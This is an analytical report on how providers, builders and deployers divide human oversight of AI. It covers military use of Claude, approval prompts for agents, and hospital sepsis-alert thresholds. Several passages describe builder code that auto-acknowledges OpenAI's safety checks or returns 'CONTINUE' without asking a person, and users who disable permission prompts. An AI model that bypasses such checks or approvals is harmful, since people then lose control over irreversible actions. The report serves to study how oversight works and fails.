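Enforcement becomes harder still when a provider publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A deployer can then run the model on its own computers, so the provider has no traffic to monitor and no account to suspend. The provider also cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

A provider that lets people download its model can still attach a usage policy to the licence and sue a company that breaks the policy, or refuse to license later models to that company. But it first has to learn of the breach from a journalist, a whistleblower or a court case. It could vet people before they download the model, though this would be of little use once copies circulated elsewhere.

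Meta, which released the weights of its Llama 4 model, scored 40% for usage policies, or two of the five available points. Every company in the index earned the points for naming permitted users and permitted uses, so Meta must have earned nothing for disclosing how it enforces its policy or how often. Meta may have chosen not to publish this information, or it may have little to report about copies it cannot see. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also publish weights, each earned three points.

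Many deployers use a downloadable model through a cloud company that runs it for them. The cloud company can then monitor traffic and suspend accounts under its own terms. It has the same difficulty telling whether anyone reviews the output, and it usually knows less about the model than the company that trained it.

In return for this lack of supervision, the deployer can study the model's internals, as Wang did, and use the results to decide which cases people should review. For downloadable models, the application builder and the deployer therefore end up designing the oversight, whatever the provider's policy requires.

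### Claude and the Pentagon

Military use was a harder test of a provider's conditions, because a government has far more power than a recruitment vendor. Anthropic's current policy forbids customers from using Claude to operate software for targeting or firing weapons, or to track people without their consent for purposes such as battlefield management. But the policy lets Anthropic agree to different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, so the public text doesn't show what a particular military contract permits. The current text is also newer than the events of early 2026.

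ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to companies' terms, reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security by 27 February 2026. Anthropic had refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The restriction on autonomous weapons in effect requires human oversight, since it rules out weapons that attack without a person's decision.

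Both sides have a serious case. The armed forces answer to the law, the courts and elected officials for how they fight, and a commander needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. The armed forces also know far more than Anthropic about their targets and procedures. But Anthropic knows how its model can fail, and once the model is running inside a military system that Anthropic can't inspect, the contract may be its only remaining protection.

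Usage policies depend on the provider being able to punish a customer by cutting off access. In this case the Pentagon was the customer, and it punished Anthropic with a designation that could discourage other parts of the government from buying the company's products.

OpenAI sets limits on similar subjects in its principles for national security partnerships, which state that it will not support mass domestic surveillance, or high-stakes decisions, including those over the use of force, "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". Its usage policy requires these customers to seek approval first, so before the work begins, OpenAI can at least ask how people will review the output. Much of what counts as "appropriate" is still open to negotiation.

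### Maven and the Minab school strike

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after the ConductAtlas entry. American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

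Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

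The strike on the school and the use of Maven in the campaign are not in serious doubt. The claim that Maven was running Claude rests on press reports, as do the explanations of what went wrong. No public finding establishes or rules out that Claude helped select the school.

The campaign's speed isn't enough to tell whether people reviewed the targets carefully. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work in parallel, and they may have prepared some targets before the war. If each review took one person 30 minutes, about 21 people working around the clock could have reviewed them all. Only the military's records would show how long anyone spent on the school.

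Amodei's two statements are compatible. In the first, he described how the process is supposed to work, and in the second, he said he did not know what had happened in one case. Secrecy may partly explain this, since a supplier would not normally see the records of a military strike. Even so, Anthropic had fought the Pentagon over human control of weapons, and months after one of the war's worst strikes its chief executive could not say whether the company's model had been involved.

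A human making the final decision would not have prevented all of the reported failures, and a contract that requires this does not address their possible causes. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful reviewer could have approved the strike in good faith, and only the military could have corrected the information. If people relied too heavily on the AI, the causes might include Palantir's screens, the military's training and workload, or how confidently the model presented its answers. If somebody ignored a warning, investigators would need to know who received it and whether that person had the authority to stop the strike.

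## AI agents: who builds the approval prompt

A usage policy can require a person to review an AI's work, but the model provider usually can't see whether anyone does. AI agents allow a more direct approach, because the software can pause before an action and show an approval prompt, which asks someone to approve it. Model providers build these prompts into their own products, but customers who build agents on a provider's API have to build the prompts themselves.

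### From proposal to action

A language model cannot send an email or delete a file by itself. It produces a structured request, known as a tool call, and other software carries it out. If an employer's recruitment agent is about to reject an applicant, the steps might be as follows:

1. The model proposes a tool call to send an email, including the address and the text.
2. The application checks its rules and decides whether to send the email, block it or ask first.
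3. If the application asks, a recruiter sees a description of the action.
4. The recruiter approves or refuses.
5. The application sends the email or cancels it, and returns the result to the model.

| Step | Provider's own product | Product that a customer builds on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the action | Provider's model | Provider's model, following the builder's instructions |
| Deciding whether to ask | Provider sets the default; users and employers can change it | Application builder, sometimes with a warning from the provider's API |
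| Describing the action | Provider | Application builder |
| Answering | The user | The user, or a line of the builder's code |
| Running the action | Provider's software | Application builder's software |

A builder's code can answer in place of a person, and the model provider may have no way to tell the difference.

### The Model Context Protocol recommends a human

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools such as databases and calendars. A "server" offers the tools, and a "host" application runs the model and interacts with the user. Technical standards use MUST for a requirement and SHOULD for a recommendation that a builder may ignore for a good reason.

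Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. It also recommends that applications show confirmation prompts and let users see a tool's inputs before the call is sent. But "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model". The November 2025 version of the page (Model Context Protocol, 2025) has the same wording.

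An overview of the November version, also from Model Context Protocol (2025), has a firmer rule: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." But it also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The message that calls a tool contains the tool's name and inputs, but the standard doesn't require it to show that anyone approved the call, so a server can't refuse unapproved calls.

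The standard requires host applications to treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. An application that skipped the approval prompt for any tool labelled harmless would let the tool's maker decide whether a person reviews its use.

Leaving the prompt to the host makes sense because only the host deals directly with the user. MCP still works this way, even as servers have gained more control over what users see. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes an extension that lets servers supply their own buttons and forms inside the host. Anything a user does there goes through "the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call". But if the host's builder never added a prompt to that path, the server's form won't have one either.

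Approval prompts can also fail to appear after a builder turns them on. Agno, which makes a framework for building agents, announced in *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026) that its confirmation settings "now correctly" apply to MCP tools. Before that January update, some builders had presumably turned on a prompt that didn't always appear.

### OpenAI's API requires an acknowledgement

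OpenAI's computer-use tool lets a model operate a browser or desktop by looking at screenshots and requesting clicks and keystrokes. The API can attach a "pending safety check" to an action that looks risky. Steel, a company that runs browsers for agents, says in its guide *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* that the action doesn't take effect until the application acknowledges the check by sending back its identifier.

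OpenAI has enforced this step. In a 2025 thread on its developer forum, *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer reports that the API returned an error because the application had not acknowledged a safety check. He asks how to stop the error or have the model ignore it and continue.

The API requires an acknowledgement but not a human decision. *Class ResponseComputerToolCallOutputItem*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java software, describes the checks as "acknowledged by the developer". A developer can acknowledge them in code, without showing anything to the person whose account the agent is using.

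Steel's starter code "auto-acknowledges everything", and Steel tells builders to turn this off for production and put each check before a human. A builder who forgets ships a product in which no human reviews the checks. Orgo, which also supplies computers for agents, keeps a person in the loop for the same checks in its example. Two builders could therefore use the same OpenAI model and give their customers opposite defaults, depending on whose example they copied.

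OpenAI's current example is stricter. In its main guide to computer use, OpenAI notes that pending safety checks "stop this sample" and tells developers to add human approval only when their application can handle it. In its integration guide, OpenAI states the main principle that "the model's request to act is not user permission." It tells developers to apply the consent rules in their own application and suggests three levels.

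| What the application should do | OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|
| Hand control to the user | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Ask immediately before the action | Deleting data, sending a message, confirming a payment, taking a medical-care action |
| Rely on permission in the user's original request | Logging in to a site the user named, uploading a file, renaming a file |

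This provider guidance is useful because it turns OpenAI's experience with many agents into rules that a builder can program. Under these rules, the recruitment agent would have to ask for approval before sending a rejection email, since the email represents the employer to someone else. But the builder has to write the code for this approval step.

OpenAI's newer method leaves even more of the design to builders. OpenAI recommends that its model GPT-6 Astra write a short program to operate the screen instead of requesting individual clicks. One program can perform many actions, so a person who approves it has to understand code and predict what it will do. OpenAI's example requires approval before running each program, which OpenAI calls "a conservative demonstration". A finished product has to check permissions for each action while the program runs. The application receives the program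 as an ordinary tool call, and the example has no step for handling the API's safety checks.

According to Google's *Computer use*, the API can mark an action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. If an action needs confirmation, the application should "prompt the end user" and report the confirmation back. Yet Google's sample function prints the reason for the warning and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. It is obviously a placeholder, but if a hurried developer left it unchanged, the software would approve every flagged action. Google also lets developers disable some of the policies behind these warnings, such as the one on changing data.

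### When the provider builds the whole prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, runs commands and edits files on the user's computer. Anthropic trains the model, decides when the agent must ask the user for approval and writes the prompt. It originally chose a strict default, under which "every file write and bash command asks for approval", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. (Bash is a program that runs typed commands.) Users could turn the prompts off with a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

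OpenAI also built confirmation prompts into Operator, its own browser agent. The Operator System Card lists them alongside refusals of high-risk tasks and active monitoring. Both companies can therefore require a prompt in their own products in a way they can't when another firm builds the interface. They can also see how people respond to it.

### How often people say yes

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93%. High approval rates, like the low override rates that IMDA warns about, don't prove carelessness, since most commands are routine. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Users clearly read some requests, although they often reject a plan just because they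 prefer a different approach.

Many users also chose to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a common programming language, which in practice permits almost anything. The strict default had led a good number of people to turn off review entirely, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts off.

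Anthropic's best evidence on attention comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

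The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. However, they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Some of the decline may reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click without reading get there sooner. But even the 17% is very low for commands that a programmer should have recognised as dangerous.

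An independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The survey covered seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Careful code review apparently doesn't carry over to approval prompts, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

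The percentages may not hold for developers in general. Respondents reported their own habits, and the researchers recruited them through social media, referrals and a paid survey site. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out those that were incomplete, duplicate or suspiciously fast, among others. "At least one kind" is also an easy threshold to meet, since the action that most people allowed without careful review was access to the internet or connected tools, which is often harmless.

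### Watching instead of approving

Some people who stop approving each action supervise the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

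Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points. The rate may also have risen because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction however closely users watch. Interrupting an agent also cannot undo an email it has already sent.

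The same study is the closest thing to a survey of agents that other companies build. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify them. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls in the simplest tasks to 67% in complex ones.

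Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because its checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. However, Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems, so the true figure could be higher. "Involved" also doesn't necessarily mean that a person approved the action. The sample covers one provider, nearly half of it is software engineering, and agents that make more calls count for more.

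When Wu and colleagues asked developers about their own precautions, 63% said they require approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% said they restrict what the agent can access, and only 20% said they log or audit what it does. The developers were describing how they use agents, so their answers don't show which approvals third-party products require by default.

No one appears to have published an audit of how many third-party agents show an approval prompt before taking the actions on OpenAI's or Google's lists. Such an audit would be much easier than one of human review in hiring, because anyone using the product can see the prompt. A researcher could set up test accounts, tell each agent to delete a file, send a message and buy something cheap, and record which agents show a prompt first.

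### Why more prompts can mean less review

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times in a day and one of the commands is dangerous. Reading each prompt for 30 seconds would take 50 minutes, and 99 of the 100 readings would turn up nothing. Most people will start to click faster, which is fairly reasonable given what they have seen so far. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that found people give less attention to repeated warnings, and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

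Cutting the number of prompts should help, but perhaps not enough. Going by Anthropic's experiment, a user has about a 5% chance of stopping a dangerous command that comes late in the day. A filter might reduce the 100 prompts to ten and keep the dangerous one nine times out of ten. The user's chance would then triple to about 15% (0.9 × 17%), which is still poor. People might pay more attention to prompts they rarely see, but the experiment did not test this.

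OpenAI advises builders to let the agent finish all the safe work first, ask for approval just before the risky step, explain the risk, and combine several imminent actions into one request. This gives the person fewer prompts and a clearer reason to read each one.

A sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach, removes the need for many prompts. Nobody has to approve deleting a file if the agent can only touch copies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

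A research prototype called *Hedwig* (2026) uses a developer's approvals, rejections and corrections to learn when it should ask for approval. Its designers had not yet tested it in a user study. The approach suits users who answer carefully, but if a user approves everything by reflex, the software could learn to stop asking.

### Anthropic replaces most prompts with a classifier

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026 and, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), made it available to all users in July. A classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks a call, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval.

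On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The change could therefore reach existing users the next time they opened the product, whereas AWS's safer defaults covered only new machines. Users who had set a different default kept it. Anthropic left auto mode optional at that point for enterprise and API customers to give administrators time to review the change.

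In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed. For this kind of error, also asking a person to approve every command would therefore have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, an AI model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

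Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since people can leave an agent working for longer if it stops less often. It reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The gap between 89% and 13.6% is probably too wide for the test's design to explain entirely. Still, the published comparison omits the share of safe commands that the classifier blocks by mistake, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work the extra caution disrupts.

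The classifier also detects only some of the problems people check for. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A classifier can recognise a command that wipes a disk without any information about the user's project, but a harmless command that serves the wrong goal is much harder to recognise. That may be why people push back on plans much more than on commands, and it suggests that providers should direct users' attention to plans.

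### Leaving the choice to deployers

The same action can be trivial in one organisation and disastrous in another, as when an agent deletes a folder from a disposable test machine or from a server that holds patients' records. Anthropic improved its classifier partly by giving it more information about the local environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic can collect this information inside Claude Code, but when another company builds the agent, the model provider knows only what that company sends it.

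Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to prescribe particular kinds of interaction. It warns that requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and favours focusing on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its later experiment supports the narrower point about approvals, since the compulsory prompt stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

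But the deployer is often one employee working to a deadline. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

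An organisation can make this choice more carefully than an individual in the middle of a task. Anthropic lets administrators set a default for everyone or turn auto mode off. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and only the deployer can say which changes those are.

### A minimum that the provider enforces

The best argument for a minimum is that the person at risk often didn't choose the design. Someone who gives a third-party agent access to their email can't know that its builder copied starter code that acknowledges every safety check. The model provider can at least require the agent to stop before a few actions that are risky almost everywhere. Although OpenAI and Google compete, both their lists include payments, messages to other people and the deletion of data.

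Claude Code has a limited version of such a minimum. Its auto mode classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this can still leave auto mode or run the command personally, but has to do so deliberately.

Enforcing this through an API is harder. The provider can withhold the next step until it receives an acknowledgement, much as iPLEDGE withholds a drug until the system has a test result. But the builder's code can supply the acknowledgement itself. To be sure of reaching a person, the provider would have to ask the end user directly, perhaps on a page it hosts. This would show the provider more of what its customers' users do, and would stall any agent that works overnight with nobody present. It also wouldn't cover models that builders download and run themselves.

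Providers could fix their examples with much less effort. OpenAI's current sample stops at a safety check it can't handle, so a builder who copies it has to do some work before the agent can get past that check. Google could make its placeholder stop too.

Even a short list of compulsory prompts would suit some deployers badly. If every rejection email needed its own prompt, an employer whose agent rejects 9,000 applicants would face 9,000 prompts. Under OpenAI's advice to group imminent actions, the employer might face a single prompt for all of them, which is no better than rejecting a filtered list in one click. The provider can require the agent to stop before it sends the emails, but someone who knows the applicants and the recruiters' workload has to decide which rejections a person should read first.

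## Hospital prediction tools: the vendor's model, the hospital's alerts

Many American hospitals use software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill, so that staff can examine them sooner. They often get it from the company that supplies their electronic health record system, which holds patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. According to *Are hospitals actually using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review, 80% of hospitals use models from their records vendor, though this figure appears to cover only hospitals with predictive AI.

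The vendor is both model provider and application builder here, and the hospital is the deployer. The hospital still makes many of the decisions about oversight. To adopt a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the two typically divide the work as follows:

1. The vendor trains a model on past patients' records and describes its inputs and accuracy.
2. The hospital turns the model on, sometimes after adjusting it to its own patients.
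3. The software gives each patient a score and keeps updating it.
4. The hospital chooses the alert threshold, the score at which the software notifies somebody.
5. The hospital decides who receives the alert and what they must do, such as examine the patient or order blood tests.

The alert threshold determines which patients get a closer look. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). But staff who receive too many false alarms may stop responding promptly.

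### The 2021 test in Michigan

Epic Systems, a large health records vendor, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Hospitals could see the scores, but the model was proprietary and independent researchers had published little about its accuracy.

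An earlier study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. The study counted an alert if the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, before sepsis began.

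| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was right. Doctors had recognised many of the flagged cases themselves. Of the patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics promptly.

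The Michigan team found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, much worse than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair point about the 67%, since a lower threshold would have caught more cases. But it doesn't explain the low AUC, which shows that the model ranked patients poorly whatever threshold a hospital chose.

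The model's design was probably part of the problem. Wong and colleagues note that it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can look accurate by repeating the doctor's suspicion. They also note its limited generalisability. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in outside tests of the first model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures may therefore have been right for some hospitals, but a hospital buying the model could not know whether it was one of them.

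A hospital could still get some benefit from the first model. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned emergency patients to usual care, or to usual care plus sepsis alerts sent to both doctors and pharmacists. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. The trial covered only one emergency department, but it suggests that choosing who receives an alert can matter as much as improving the score.

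### Epic's second model

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, is trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and can be tuned to each hospital's past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. This time the results were in line with Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86.

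To compare the four systems, the researchers found the threshold at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% |

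Epic could not have chosen one good threshold for all four hospitals. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's 14. Snowflake's login rule could suit every customer, but these hospitals needed different settings even after tuning the same model.

The last column shows that a limit the vendor knows about can affect hospitals differently. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour but had no blood count. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so a model that caught 60% of the rest caught about 42% of the total (0.6 × 0.7). Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert. But Epic can't know how many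 patients the limit affects without knowing how quickly each hospital's laboratory returns results.

The study may overstate the new model's accuracy. The researchers used orders for tests and antibiotics to identify sepsis, and staff may have placed more of those orders because they saw the model's alerts, although sepsis rates did not change after the model was introduced. The researchers also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

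Hospitals have been slow to switch to the new model, even though it did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Some AWS customers likewise kept the older metadata service after AWS released a safer version.

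### What moving the threshold costs

Michigan's results give a rough idea of the choice a hospital faces. After the exclusions, about 41 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of those patients also flagged 17% of the others. The other two rows below are estimates. They assume the scores of patients with and without sepsis, after rescaling, form two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

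| Threshold, per 1,000 patients | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, catching 40% | 16 | 25 | about 70 |
| As reported, catching 60% | 25 | 16 | about 163 |
| Lower, catching 80% | 33 | 8 | about 340 |

Lowering the threshold from the middle row to the bottom one would catch about eight more patients and add about 180 false alarms, or 22 for each extra patient. Going from the top row to the middle one adds only about 11 for each extra patient. The number rises because the remaining cases are harder to tell apart from everybody else.

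Whether 22 false alarms are too many depends on what follows an alert. If a nurse checks the patient for two minutes after each one, the false alarms take 44 minutes of nursing time. If each alert leads to blood tests and antibiotics, 22 people receive tests and treatment they may not need. The vendor can supply the numbers in the table, but the hospital has to weigh them against its staffing and procedures.

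The same model can also look very different depending on whether one counts patients or alerts. The table counts each patient once, however many times the score crosses the threshold. Wong and colleagues found that if alerts are meant to predict sepsis within the next 12 hours, a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 of them per case. For the next four hours, the range was 24 to 69. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total considerably but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate. A vendor that advertises only the per-patient figures would be accurate, but nurses would face more alerts per case than those figures suggest.

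### Do hospitals test the models themselves?

Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients. In a 2023 national survey, 1,696 hospitals (65% of those surveyed) reported using predictive models, according to MedTech Dive. An analysis in *Health Affairs* found that 61% of these hospitals had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reported. Roughly 660 hospitals were therefore using models without having checked their accuracy locally.

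The latest national figures are higher. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Of the hospitals that used it, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after launch, according to Healthcare Dive.

Some of this improvement may be real, but the two sets of figures are not clearly comparable. The 2023 analysis covered tests on a hospital's own data, while the 2024 figures cover evaluation more generally, which might include reading the vendor's results. Hospitals were also describing their own work, and a hospital that had carefully tested one of its ten models might give the same answer as one that had tested all ten.

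In the 2023 data, hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. In 2024, half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other hospitals. Among rural hospitals, 56% used it, compared with 81% of urban ones. So the hospitals least able to check a vendor's model are also less likely to have one, but those that do have one depend heavily on the vendor.

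Even with more staff, a small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to measure precisely how well its alert threshold works. Suppose it has 2,000 stays a year, of which 70 involve sepsis, and finds that its threshold catches 60% of them. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 72%. The hospital would need several years of records to narrow that range much, and the vendor might replace the model in the meantime. Epic could combine results from many similar hospitals, if they agreed to share them.

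It is also unclear who has to act on a bad result. According to Becker's Hospital Review, three-quarters of hospitals said several groups shared oversight of their predictive AI. Sharing oversight may bring in people with different expertise, but it can leave nobody clearly responsible for changing a threshold.

### A label for prediction models

For almost two years, US rules have required records vendors to give hospitals some of the information they would need. ONC certifies records software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Under a rule that ONC issued in January 2024, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to offer users 31 "source attributes" from January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover, including:

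- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performed;
- plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

Vendors also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied. ONC's *Decision support interventions* applies this duty regardless of who developed the tool, so it also covered other companies' models that vendors sold as part of their products. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

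ONC had estimated that better information could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, by leading hospitals to choose more sensitive models. In December 2025 it proposed dropping the requirement (Federal Register, 2025). It argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that vendors found the rules burdensome while many other technology companies did not have to follow them. It also cited President Trump's order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

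ONC argued that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It had also found no evidence that the disclosures had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the disclosures had been available for less than a year and a hospital committee that reads one before buying a tool has no reason to say so publicly. The vendors' software might have recorded who opened the disclosures, but ONC cited no such records. Supporters of the rule don't seem to have produced evidence of use either. Doctors respond unevenly to drug warnings, so it's plausible that few clinicians would consult the disclosures during a shift. But commenters told ONC that the main readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams.

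A large majority of commenters opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. NRHA, an association for rural health care, had supported the original rule partly because it made algorithms more transparent, and said rural hospitals had invested significantly to comply. ONC still went ahead with the removal in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published in late October. The rule drops many of the cuts ONC had proposed elsewhere, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34. But *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that it ends both the source attributes and the risk-management duty for predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

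Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large health system could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital would have less influence over its vendor and is less likely to have staff who can test the model without the vendor's help.

Even with a perfect label, hospitals would have had to work out their own thresholds. Michigan could have learned from the label about the missing blood counts and the model's performance elsewhere, but not that it needed a threshold of 14 when Emory needed 37.

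### Safe design before warnings

Makers of medical devices follow an order of preference for dealing with risks. The international standard ISO 14971 requires them to consider three kinds of measure, in this order:

1. Make the design itself safe.
2. Add protective measures to the device or its manufacture.
3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

The maker of a pump that delivers medicine into a vein might first shape the connector so that it cannot fit the wrong tube, then add an alarm that stops the pump if air enters the line, and finally warn about the remaining risks in the manual. The first two measures don't depend on a nurse remembering what the manual says.

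The same order could apply to a sepsis model.

| Measure | Possible use in a sepsis model | What the hospital contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Train the model to find cases that doctors have not already suspected | Past records for tuning and testing |
| Protective measure | Hold back unreliable first-hour scores; silence repeat alerts | Decisions about timing and exceptions |
| Safety information | Publish accuracy and known limits; recommend a range of thresholds | Staff who read it and act on it |

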